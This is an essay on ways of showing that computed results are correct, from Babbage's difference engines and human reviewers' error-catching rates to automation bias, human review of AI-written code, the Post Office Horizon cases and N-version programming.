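# Must a Person Check Every Machine Calculation? Ways of Showing That Computed Results Are Correct

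## The argument that a person must check the machine

Anyone who wants to use a machine's answer has to decide whether to believe it. Checking a computed result means finding a reason to believe it other than the fact that the machine produced it. People check results by reading the output, running the calculation again, testing the answer against the problem, working out how large the error could be, or proving something about the program. The need for checking is as old as the first plans for automatic calculation in the 1820s. It raises the worry that checking might take as much labour as the machine saved.

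One can turn that worry into an argument with three premises:

1. A machine can give a wrong result without giving any sign that the result is wrong.
2. Nobody should rely on a result from such a source unless someone or something has checked it.
3. Only a person's check counts, because a machine that checks is open to the same doubt as a machine that calculates.

It follows that a person must check every result. And if checking a result takes as much work as calculating it, the machine saves the person no work.

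This wording is a reconstruction. Parts of the argument appear in the history of computing, but none of the people named below made the whole argument. One of them, Charles Babbage, claimed to have designed a machine for which the first premise was false.

### Babbage and his critics

Late in 1820 the Astronomical Society of London commissioned a new set of star tables. "Computer" then meant a person who calculates, and according to Roberts, in *History of Babbage's First Difference Engine*, two of them worked out each page independently so that their figures could be compared. In 1821 the mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel did the comparing. Babbage wrote in 1839 that the figures disagreed so often that he exclaimed, "I wish to God these calculations had been executed by steam," and that Herschel replied that it was quite possible. Collier (1970), in *The Little Engines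 that Could've*, compares this account with two earlier ones. In the earliest, a manuscript from 1822, Babbage does not say whether he or Herschel had the idea. In the same manuscript, which Campbell-Kelly (1987) also quotes in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, Babbage complains that comparing and verifying the human computers' work tried the patience of those in charge.

Babbage went on to design difference engines, machines that fill in a mathematical table by repeated addition. He did not assume that a machine would be infallible. Swade's *Automatic Computation* describes the safeguards Babbage built into his second design, of the late 1840s. Toothed wheels hold the digits, and at set points in each cycle a wedge drives in between the teeth. If a wheel has drifted slightly, the wedge pushes it back into place. If it has drifted more than 2¼ degrees, it stands between two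 digits, and the wedge strikes a tooth and jams the engine. Babbage boasted that the engine would "calculate rightly or not at all". This seems overstated, because the wedge would still fit if a wheel came to rest squarely on the wrong digit, and no lock could detect that an operator had set the wrong starting numbers.

The experts who rejected the engines had other concerns. George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised the Treasury in 1842 that the engines were "useless", and the government dropped the project soon after. Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* calls his opposition reasoned and credible, but confined to practical table-making, mainly as the Greenwich Observatory did it. In Sweden, the publisher Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard had built a working model of a difference engine inspired by Babbage's. The astronomer Nils Selander sat on the commission that tested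 the model in 1843 and certified that it worked. A year later, according to Merzbach's *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (1977), the Swedish Academy of Sciences would not promise that a full-sized machine would benefit the nation enough to match its cost, and the government refused to fund it. Swade lists Selander and the French astronomer Le Verrier with Airy among those who rejected the engines for table-making, but does not give Selander's or Le Verrier's reasons.

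The grounds on record, then, concern cost and usefulness. Swade lays some of the blame on Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer whose 1834 article presented the engines mainly as a cure for errors in printed tables. Babbage's own early papers had focused more on the new mathematics the engines might make possible, and Lardner's emphasis left the engines' defenders relying on their weakest argument.

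The critics may still have been right about the labour. Babbage reckoned that a set of French tables which had employed ninety-six calculators would need only twelve with an engine. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, thought this sort of claim overstated, because the engine could do only the final stage, filling in values between ones that people had already worked out, and the remaining work was still onerous. Two Scheutz engines went into service. Wilkes says that they worked exactly as designed but fell out of use, perhaps because they were more trouble than they were worth. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, owned one of them, and its *No Longer in the Collection* (2023) gives a harsher account, recording that the engine was not reliable enough for constant use and that its value depended on the skill of whoever had to fix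 it. A calculating machine can therefore fail to save labour for reasons that have little to do with checking its answers.

Around 1970, long after electronic computers had replaced gear wheels, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra still questioned the grounds for trusting their answers. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he wrote that the most amazing thing about computers was "the uncertain grounds on account of which we attach any validity to their output". He said the uncertainty starts with the belief that the hardware works, and gave the example of a multiplying circuit with far too many possible inputs to test them all. He did not conclude that people should recheck the output, and pointed out that a computation small enough to recheck would be easier to do by hand in the first place. Berkeley (1949), in *Giant Brains; or, Machines that Think*, had already said that people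 built the new machines to solve problems for which a human life is far too short.

If only a person's check counts, and no person could finish checking a calculation of that size in a lifetime, then nobody may rely on the result. This conclusion is stronger than the usual one, that the machine saves no labour. Either much of what people think they know from computers is not knowledge, or one of the premises is false.

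### Three questions in one

The argument is persuasive largely because the word "wrong" is vague. Suppose a clerk wants to know whether 8,051 is prime, meaning that the only whole numbers that divide it are 1 and itself. A program divides it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and prints "prime" if it never finds a divisor. The clerk could be misled in three different ways.

- Did the machine carry out the arithmetic correctly? A faulty circuit might show a remainder on division by 83 when there is none, and the machine would then wrongly print "prime".
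- Was the program right? Suppose the programmer made it stop at 80. Every division is then faultless and the machine still prints "prime", because 8,051 is 83 × 97 and the smaller factor lies beyond the stopping point.
- Did the clerk pose the right problem? Suppose he meant to type 8,053. The machine tells him, correctly, that 8,051 is not prime. But 8,053 is prime, and he goes away with the wrong idea about the number he cared about.

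Babbage's locks protect only the arithmetic. Dijkstra first doubts the hardware, but most of his essay is about whether programs are correct. Neither a perfect engine nor a perfect program would have helped the clerk who mistyped his number. The demand that a person check the result seems most reasonable for errors like his, because somebody has to know what the calculation was for.

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a correct result, or a correct program, must satisfy. In the same example, it might require the program to print "not prime" if some whole number greater than 1 and smaller than the given number divides it, and "prime" otherwise. A *checker* is a person or program that accepts or rejects a result that someone or something else produced.

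Now suppose that the machine prints "not prime" along with the pair 83 and 97. The pair is a *certificate*, extra output that comes with an answer so that the checker doesn't have to redo the work. The checker confirms that both numbers are whole and greater than 1, then multiplies them to see whether the product is 8,051. One multiplication replaces the 82 trial divisions, from 2 up to 83, that the search required.

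*Soundness* is the property that a checker does not accept a wrong result, or does so only with a stated small probability. This checker is sound for the answer "not prime" because if the product of 83 and 97 is 8,051, then 8,051 is not prime, whatever errors the machine made in finding those factors. The checker cannot confirm the answer "prime", since a prime has no such pair of factors, and that answer would need another kind of certificate. Soundness does not require a checker to accept right answers, so a checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

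The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable. If the clerk multiplies on paper, it consists of his multiplication and the specification. If he has a program do it, the base also includes the hardware and the compiler, the software that translates a program's text into instructions the hardware can run. The program that searched for the factors is not in the trusted base. Because every check of this kind relies on the specification, none can catch the mistyped number.

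### Where one can resist it

People also make mistakes without showing it, which is the most obvious problem with this argument. In 1821 two human computers worked from the same formulae and their sheets disagreed repeatedly, though nothing on either sheet marked the wrong figures. If a machine needs checking because its errors can go unmarked, so does the person who checks it. L. J. Comrie, who ran the British Nautical Almanac Office in the 1930s, was more consistent. Wilkes, who sat on the same tables committee, remembered him as no more willing to trust a machine than a person.

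A defender of the human check could make the weaker claim that people and machines tend to fail in different ways, so a person can catch errors that a second machine might miss. This is plausible, and it supports including a person among the checkers, but it doesn't show that only the person's check counts.

The assumption about the work of checking is weaker still, because a check can take far less work than the calculation. Babbage saw this at the outset. In 1822 he told the Astronomical Society that, with his arrangements for setting type by machine, "there shall not exist the possibility of error in any printed copy", as Collier and MacLachlan quote him in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*. In an open letter that year to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, Babbage suggested that readers who still feared a mistake could work out the last number on the page beforehand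 and compare it with the last number the engine set up. If the two agreed, he argued, the whole page must be correct. If they disagreed, the engine could do the page again in a few hours.

The table he used for demonstrations, the values of x² + x + 41, shows why this nearly works. The engine starts from 41 and builds each value by adding to the one before, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and so on. The thirtieth entry, for x = 29, should be 841 + 29 + 41 = 911, which anyone can work out directly with one multiplication and two additions. An error in an earlier addition carries forward, so it will almost always make the thirtieth entry wrong too. Checking that one entry by hand therefore gives good evidence that all thirty are correct. "Must be correct" is a little strong, because two errors might cancel out, and a misprint that didn't affect the wheels would not carry forward.

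Comrie's office used a commercial accounting machine for a similar check. The operator entered a value from a table, and the machine printed it, followed by its differences from neighbouring values, the differences between those differences, and so on up to the fifth order. The machine then rebuilt the original value from the printed differences and printed the result. The operator only had to check that the first and last numbers on the line matched. The check was useful because a passing fault in computing the differences would have stayed hidden only if a matching fault had occurred in rebuilding the value.

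A person also need not check results one at a time. If someone can show that a program meets its specification for every input, that work covers all its future results, and the effort per result shrinks with every run. Dijkstra answered his own doubt this way. He argued that anyone who treats a mechanism as a sealed box can only test samples, which will never cover enough cases to convince, so one has to look inside and reason about its structure. This reasoning can establish whether the program is correct, but not whether the hardware executed it faithfully on a particular run.

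Besides, a checking machine need not invite "the same doubt," because the checking program can be simpler than the program whose result it checks. A program that searches for factors may be long and full of clever shortcuts, but one that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with a third is only a few lines long, and a person can read those lines and check them himself. Some doubt about the hardware and the compiler remains, but it is smaller than the original doubt and he needs to settle it only once.

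Finally, some philosophers hold that trust does not require a prior check when there is no particular reason for suspicion. If they are right, the argument fails at its second premise, before it reaches the question of who should check.

None of these replies solves the older problem of who checks the checker. If a result counts only once a checker has passed it, and the checker counts only once another checker has passed *it*, then the chain of checks goes on forever, circles back to its start, or stops at something nobody has checked. People stop it in different places. Babbage stopped at a number someone had worked out in advance, and that person could have made a mistake too. A programmer may stop at a few lines of code he has read carefully. Anyone who holds that only a person's check counts stops at the person, and needs to explain why the chain may end there. That explanation will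 depend partly on how many mistakes people catch when they check.

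## Human checkers: how many errors they catch, and when the law requires them

In the 1820s Babbage prepared a table of the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 108,000. He had no working engine to calculate or print it, so he had people check it against tables already in print. *The Calculating Engine* (Lardner, 1834) describes the procedure. Readers compared the printer's proofs number by number with three older tables, then compared the corrected proofs with older tables again. After the printer cast the pages as solid metal plates, readers compared proofs from the plates with three tables, one of them only in part. Finally, a different set of readers compared the proofs with one of those three tables again.

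The readers found 32 errors in the sheets they read just before the casting, and eight more in the plates. History of Information's *The Most Widely Used Work of Computer Pioneer Charles Babbage* reports nine errors in the first edition, which Babbage listed after the preface and corrected in 1831. If these nine are additional to Lardner's eight from the plates, the sheets contained at least 49 errors at that last reading, and the readers caught 32 of them, or 65 per cent. If the nine include the eight, they caught about 78 per cent. Both figures assume that the casting introduced no errors. Either rate would be good for a single reading of a page of digits, but these readers, unlike most reviewers, nearly always had the right answer in the book beside them.

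Other table-makers did worse. Lardner mentions that one of the Board of Longitude's tables had a seven-folio-page list of corrections, covering more than eleven hundred errors, and that this list later needed its own list of corrections.

The sceptic's rule applies to machines, so a result that a person had worked out by hand would escape it. William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north-east of England, calculated pi by hand over more than twenty years and published 707 decimal places of it. The first 527 are right. American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014) reconstructs what probably happened next. Shanks used the formula

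π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239),

and worked out each arctangent as a long sum of fractions, 506 of them for the first. One of these fractions is a repeating decimal. To extend it beyond 530 places in the spring of 1853, he only had to copy digits he already had, and he seems to have dropped a zero while copying. The later digits of that fraction all moved one place to the left. Multiplying by 16 then carried the error up to the 528th decimal place of pi, and every digit from there on is unreliable.

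According to *A New Approximation to π* (1947), a second calculation had confirmed the first 500 places by 1854, but nobody appears to have checked the later ones until D. F. Ferguson did so in 1945. He used a different formula and, as *American Scientist* confirms, a mechanical desk calculator. The mistake he found had gone unnoticed for about ninety years. Ferguson also guarded against his own slips, with a test that would have exposed Shanks's missing zero at once. Each time he copied out a fraction to use in the sum, he multiplied the copy by the number he had divided by, to see whether he got back what he had started from.

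American Scientist reports that Shanks produced almost 530 correct digits and then made at least four mistakes in the next eighty, all in March or April of 1853. He may have been hurrying to get his book to its subscribers, or his eyesight may have been failing. Whatever the cause, his error rate depended on circumstances that readers could not see in the result, which matters for any estimate of human reliability.

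### What one reviewer leaves, and what two leave

Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and a reviewer who reads every output catches 60 per cent of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 40 remain. A second reviewer who works independently and is equally good will catch 60 per cent of those 40, which leaves 16. It takes six such reviewers, each reading all 10,000 outputs, to bring the expected number of remaining errors below one.

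This calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That is usually too optimistic, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, while the other 50 are hard, and each reviewer catches only 30 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent and one reviewer still leaves 40 errors, but 35 of these are hard ones. The second reviewer therefore leaves 25 errors, not the 16 given by the simpler calculation, and it takes eleven reviewers to get below one error.

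A spreadsheet experiment gives a rough test of which calculation is nearer the truth. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had sixty students inspect it, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. He took steps to stop them hurrying. Alone, they caught 63 per cent of the errors on average, and the groups reported 83 per cent. If each student had been equally likely to catch every error, three together should have missed about 5 per cent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). They missed 17 per cent, so the students must largely have missed the same errors.

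The gain came from pooling three separate readings, not from discussion. No group found an error that none of its members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Panko also found that the students were overconfident when they worked alone, so a reviewer may not know when to ask for a second opinion.

Professionals at work do not seem to catch more errors than students inspecting a spreadsheet with planted errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reviews the research on code inspection, in which people read a program line by line looking for faults. Individuals typically catch fewer than half of the errors in industry, and usually 40 per cent or fewer in laboratory experiments. In one of these experiments, by Johnson and Tjahjono in 1997, individuals caught 23 per cent of the planted errors and teams of three caught 44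 per cent, while three people working independently would together have caught 54 per cent. In a 1993 study of spreadsheets that Panko cites, the subjects found 56 per cent of the errors on average. Accountants did only slightly better than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

The little research there is suggests that people are poor at recognising even serious errors. Panko found no evidence for the common belief that a quick look will at least catch them.

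Whether checkers work separately before comparing their findings seems to matter more than their seniority. The 1978 paper *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* describes 59 highly experienced professionals who tested a small program by seven methods. The most effective methods, counting both errors found and cost, used pairs who worked in this way. This fits the results from Panko's groups. The 1978 experiment also showed very large differences between individuals, so the 60 per cent in the calculation above is at best an average over people. An organisation rarely knows which of its reviewers are above that average.

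A human check is worth having because it removes perhaps half of the errors, sometimes more, and a second separate reading removes a good part of the rest. But it is far from *sound*, since many wrong results still get through. When a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a result, the chance that it contains an error falls by a factor of two or three. For example, if the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, a calculation that was wrong one time in 100 is then wrong about one time in 250.

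### Checking with a machine at one's elbow

The people in these experiments knew that their job was to find errors, and they found plenty. People who monitor a machine that is nearly always right may instead show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for errors it did not flag. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both tendencies in the 1990s, using a simple flight simulator.

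Skitka describes the design of the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students sat at a screen one at a time. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching a map and a set of gauges for a hundred events that each required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss something, but that the gauges and the map were always right. They had the aid stay silent at six of the events and give a false instruction at six others.

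Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41 per cent and 3 per cent. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, about 65 per cent, although the other instruments contradicted all six. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

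Their failure to check the aid did not come from overrating it. On average they guessed that it caught 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent.

In this experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the hundred events on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aid improved overall accuracy, but the sceptic wants a person there to catch the machine's errors. The machine was wrong twelve times, and the aided students noticed or resisted fewer than six of those errors on average. Gauges on the same screen would have shown them the errors, and students without the aid read those gauges almost perfectly.

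Professionals can make such errors too, not just students with a demanding joystick task. Aviation Today describes a trial with pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the pilots were reminded of five signs, besides a warning message, that would accompany a real engine fire. When a false fire message appeared in flight, virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

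Adding a second person does not obviously help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two missed unannounced events and followed false instructions as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias made people less likely to follow false instructions, but no less likely to miss events. This may be because the training can make a person hesitate before following an instruction, but when the machine gives no signal there is nothing to hesitate over. The pairs in 1978 had quite different results, probably because they tested the program separately, while the members of a crew share one aid and can each assume that the other is watching.

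Panko's 2007 review mentions an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which students using a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted wrong suggestions.

### Reviewing code that AI systems write

Reviewers can only catch errors in what they read. This limit matters more now that AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

Software teams usually change a program through pull requests, in which a developer proposes changes, colleagues can comment on or approve them, and someone then merges them into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company's records covered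 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share that humans only approved, without comment, stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but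 approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

We can apply the earlier calculation to these shares if we assume that errors are spread evenly over the pull requests and that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in the code they review. Human reviewers then catch 53 of every 100 errors at 89 per cent coverage, and 41 at 68 per cent. If a silent approval means that nobody really read the code, the numbers fall to 23 and 13. The company's true figures could be inside or outside that range, because nobody there measured how many errors the reviewers caught.

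He and colleagues could measure what happened to the code afterwards. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the company lost a quarter of its human review coverage without harm.

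The flat merge rate is the weaker evidence, as He and colleagues point out, because more lenient review would itself keep the merge rate up. The revert rate is stronger evidence because people revert changes after they have seen what the code does. If the thinner review had let through many changes that visibly broke things at once, reverts should have risen, so the data count against a sudden collapse in quality.

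These figures are much weaker evidence of how many errors the reviewers missed. For a defect to show up as a revert, someone has to notice it, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change rather than repair it with another. Suppose that a thousand changes once contained 40 serious defects, and half of these led to reverts. If the number of defects doubled to 80 while the share leading to reverts fell to a quarter, the company would record 20 reverts in both periods. It is plausible that a smaller share of defects comes to light when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a rising volume of changes dilutes the share of reverts. A better test, following Panko, would be to plant known errors in a sample of pull requests and count how many survive review.

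People still scrutinise AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others, received about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The shortage of reviewers' time seems to have affected human-written and AI-written code alike.

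Evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that had barely changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible AI use, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. The rate was far lower, under 30 per cent at its lowest, for a group that the paper calls fleet operators. That group's rate was already lower than most in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

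*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these pull requests, newcomers and others with little ownership of the code, whose changes one would want checked most closely, got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true of purely human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, but He et al. found no such difference. People who do review AI-written code therefore seem to put at least as much effort into it as into human-written code, and the larger worry is how much of it goes unreviewed.

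### Proof that the computer was working

The sceptic's argument matters in court because an error in a computer record can send someone to prison. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a criminal court in England and Wales could not accept a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence unless the party using it proved that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to prove that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

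This required a person to testify about the machine, but nobody had to check the output itself. The witness didn't need to know much about computers either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted that a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills could give the evidence. "Operating properly" was also a vague test. Of the three questions about the clerk and his prime number, it fits the one about whether the machine carried out its instructions. A computer that correctly executes a faulty program might seem to be operating properly to everyone who uses it.

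In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It argued that the section did nothing about the main causes of error, such as someone entering the wrong data, and was becoming harder to comply with as systems grew more complex. Parliament repealed it, with effect from April 2000. Courts then relied on an older common-law presumption that a mechanical device was working at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not.

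Around the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, its new branch accounting system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Because of the presumption, prosecutors did not have to begin by proving that Horizon was reliable, and a defendant who said it was wrong had to produce some evidence. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, the supplier, held the records of known faults, and a subpostmaster at a branch terminal could see little more than the disputed total.

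In 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament, unusually, quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

It is tempting to conclude that repealing section 69 caused all this, but I don't think the history supports so simple a story.

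Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters based on its figures in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, June 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe. If the group is right, section 69 did not protect those defendants. A witness who sees a system working normally every day can honestly say that it works without knowing about a bug that affects a few branches.

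Those who want reform therefore have two complaints, one about who has to prove what and one about who gets to see the fault records. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and in particular on how to treat software-generated evidence as distinct from routine digital records such as text messages. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. A return to section 69 as it stood would address only the first complaint, and not very well. A rule that made the operator of a system hand over its fault logs would have helped the subpostmasters more, because they could have checked the logs.

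### Two people for one identification

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight before anyone has come to harm. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

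The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which means picking out a person, usually from a distance, by comparing a face or another bodily feature with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match would do the most damage.

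These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

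The requirement that the two people check separately may be the most valuable part of the two-person rule. If each person rejects 60 per cent of false matches and they judge independently, 16 of every 100 false matches get through, against 40 with one person. Two officers who look at the same screen together are closer to the flight crews, whose second member made no measurable difference. Even officers who work apart see the same two photographs, which the system paired because the faces look alike. They will therefore tend to be fooled by the same cases, and the true figure is probably between 16 and 40.

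The rule also covers only one of the two kinds of error that Skitka and her colleagues measured. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but if the system fails to recognise someone it should have, there is no match for anyone to confirm.

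## Doing the calculation twice

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony directed the calculation of a huge set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Lardner reports that at least two people calculated each number separately, and that the organisers accepted it if the results matched. Two people can make the same mistake in a sum, but there are many ways to get a number wrong, so their wrong answers should usually differ.

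Doing a calculation twice didn't always reveal errors. According to Lardner, three or more of de Prony's computers many times returned the same wrong figure. His more detailed example is the star χ Cephei, in a catalogue published by the Astronomical Society. Two computers working separately got the same wrong value for its right ascension (the equivalent of longitude in the sky). A third man, Stratford, examined the catalogue and missed the mistake. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong number. He discovered his slip by accident when he went over the work a second time.

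Printed tables could also agree because their makers had copied from earlier ones. People preparing accurate logarithms for the survey of Ireland compared several apparently independent tables and found that they shared six errors. A wider search found the same six errors in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six sets from the Continent, and in a Chinese set with no source given. Lardner traced all six errors to the tables that Adriaan Vlacq published in 1628.

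One of the six errors probably began at the press, when an 8 and a 4 came loose, stuck to the inking balls, and were put back in each other's places. Shorter tables that left out the wrong digits were still affected, because the false 8 led their compilers to round a 5 up to a 6. Babbage's table did not have this error, probably because his proofreaders compared it with Vega's, one of the few correct ones. Babbage had warned in 1822 that independent computers who use the same tables "will agree in the same errors".

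### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose that each run of a calculation goes wrong with probability p, and that a wrong run is equally likely to give any of k wrong values. Two independent runs both go wrong with probability p × p, and the second then matches the first with probability 1/k. The chance that they agree on a wrong answer is therefore about

p²/k.

If p is 0.01 and k is 1,000, this chance is one in ten million. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so k is 1 and the chance rises to one in ten thousand.

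The formula assumes that the runs fail independently and that wrong answers are spread evenly. If both were true, then with the same p and k, three people would get the same wrong figure about once in a trillion stars (p³/k²), so chance is a poor explanation for the matching errors on χ Cephei. Some step in the calculation, perhaps a sign or a correction that is easy to forget, more likely caused all three to make the same mistake.

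A *common-cause error* is a mistake that affects two supposedly independent calculations in the same way. If 5 per cent of errors are of this kind, the chance that both calculations give the same wrong answer is about 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, which is five thousand times the earlier figure. More runs barely help, because they would repeat the common-cause errors too.

This is still a good check. It reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,000, whereas the human reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors reduced it only to one in 250. A machine can do both runs and the comparison, so the person has almost nothing to do unless the results differ.

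Lardner thought the check was more decisive if the two computers used different methods, and the calculation above shows why. If a different method reduces the share of common-cause errors from 5 per cent to half a per cent, the chance of agreeing on a wrong answer drops from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in 100,000. Repeating the old method, however many times, could not lower it that far.

### Turing's precautions

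Around 1951 Alan Turing wrote a handbook for programmers of the Ferranti computer at Manchester, *Alan Turing's Manual for the Ferranti Mk. I*, which treats machine errors as a routine nuisance. Operators were to run a set of test programs every day, and could call the machine serviceable if each test ran for about five minutes without error. Programmers were also to build checks into their programs. For example, a program that had calculated the sine and cosine of an angle could add their squares and stop if the total was too far from 1.

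He also advised dividing a long calculation into parts, each short enough that the chance of an error was below about 0.2, and running each part twice. He considered matching answers "rather strong evidence" that the machine had made no mistake either time.

Dividing a job into parts matters a great deal on an unreliable machine. Suppose a job has ten parts, each with a 20 per cent chance of error. The whole job runs correctly only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), so getting two correct runs would take about 19 attempts on average. If the programmer instead repeats each part until two results agree, each part needs only two or three runs.

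When a job could not be split like this, Turing suggested dividing the machine's working storage into three equal areas and running the job in short "bursts", trying to complete each one without error. He admitted that one third of the storage would not be enough for many jobs.

A rerun reproduces every mistake in the program, so Turing relied on people to find those. The programmer worked through the instructions on paper, trying to forget what the routine was for, and wrote down what each instruction actually did. Turing also suggested giving a colleague a sheet with only every tenth line filled in and having him work out the rest. The colleague then repeats the calculation without the programmer's expectations, which could otherwise cause the same error in both calculations.

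### Separately written programs

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a more ambitious method called N-version programming. Several teams would write the same program separately, and a computer would run all the versions on each input and accept the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, fairly ordinary programs could together give very reliable results.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program for an imaginary anti-missile system, all from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and also give 240 intermediate yes-or-no results. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that they would not filter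 out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 7 times in 10,000. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

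Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities, although the programmers at the two had not been in contact.

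Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on whether failures were independent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they pointed out that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA-led study with one of the critics on its team did test for it, using 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, and also found that failures were not independent.

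Another objection was that versions that fail together do harm only if they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce a right answer has also failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome, which suggests that versions that failed together usually got the same results wrong.

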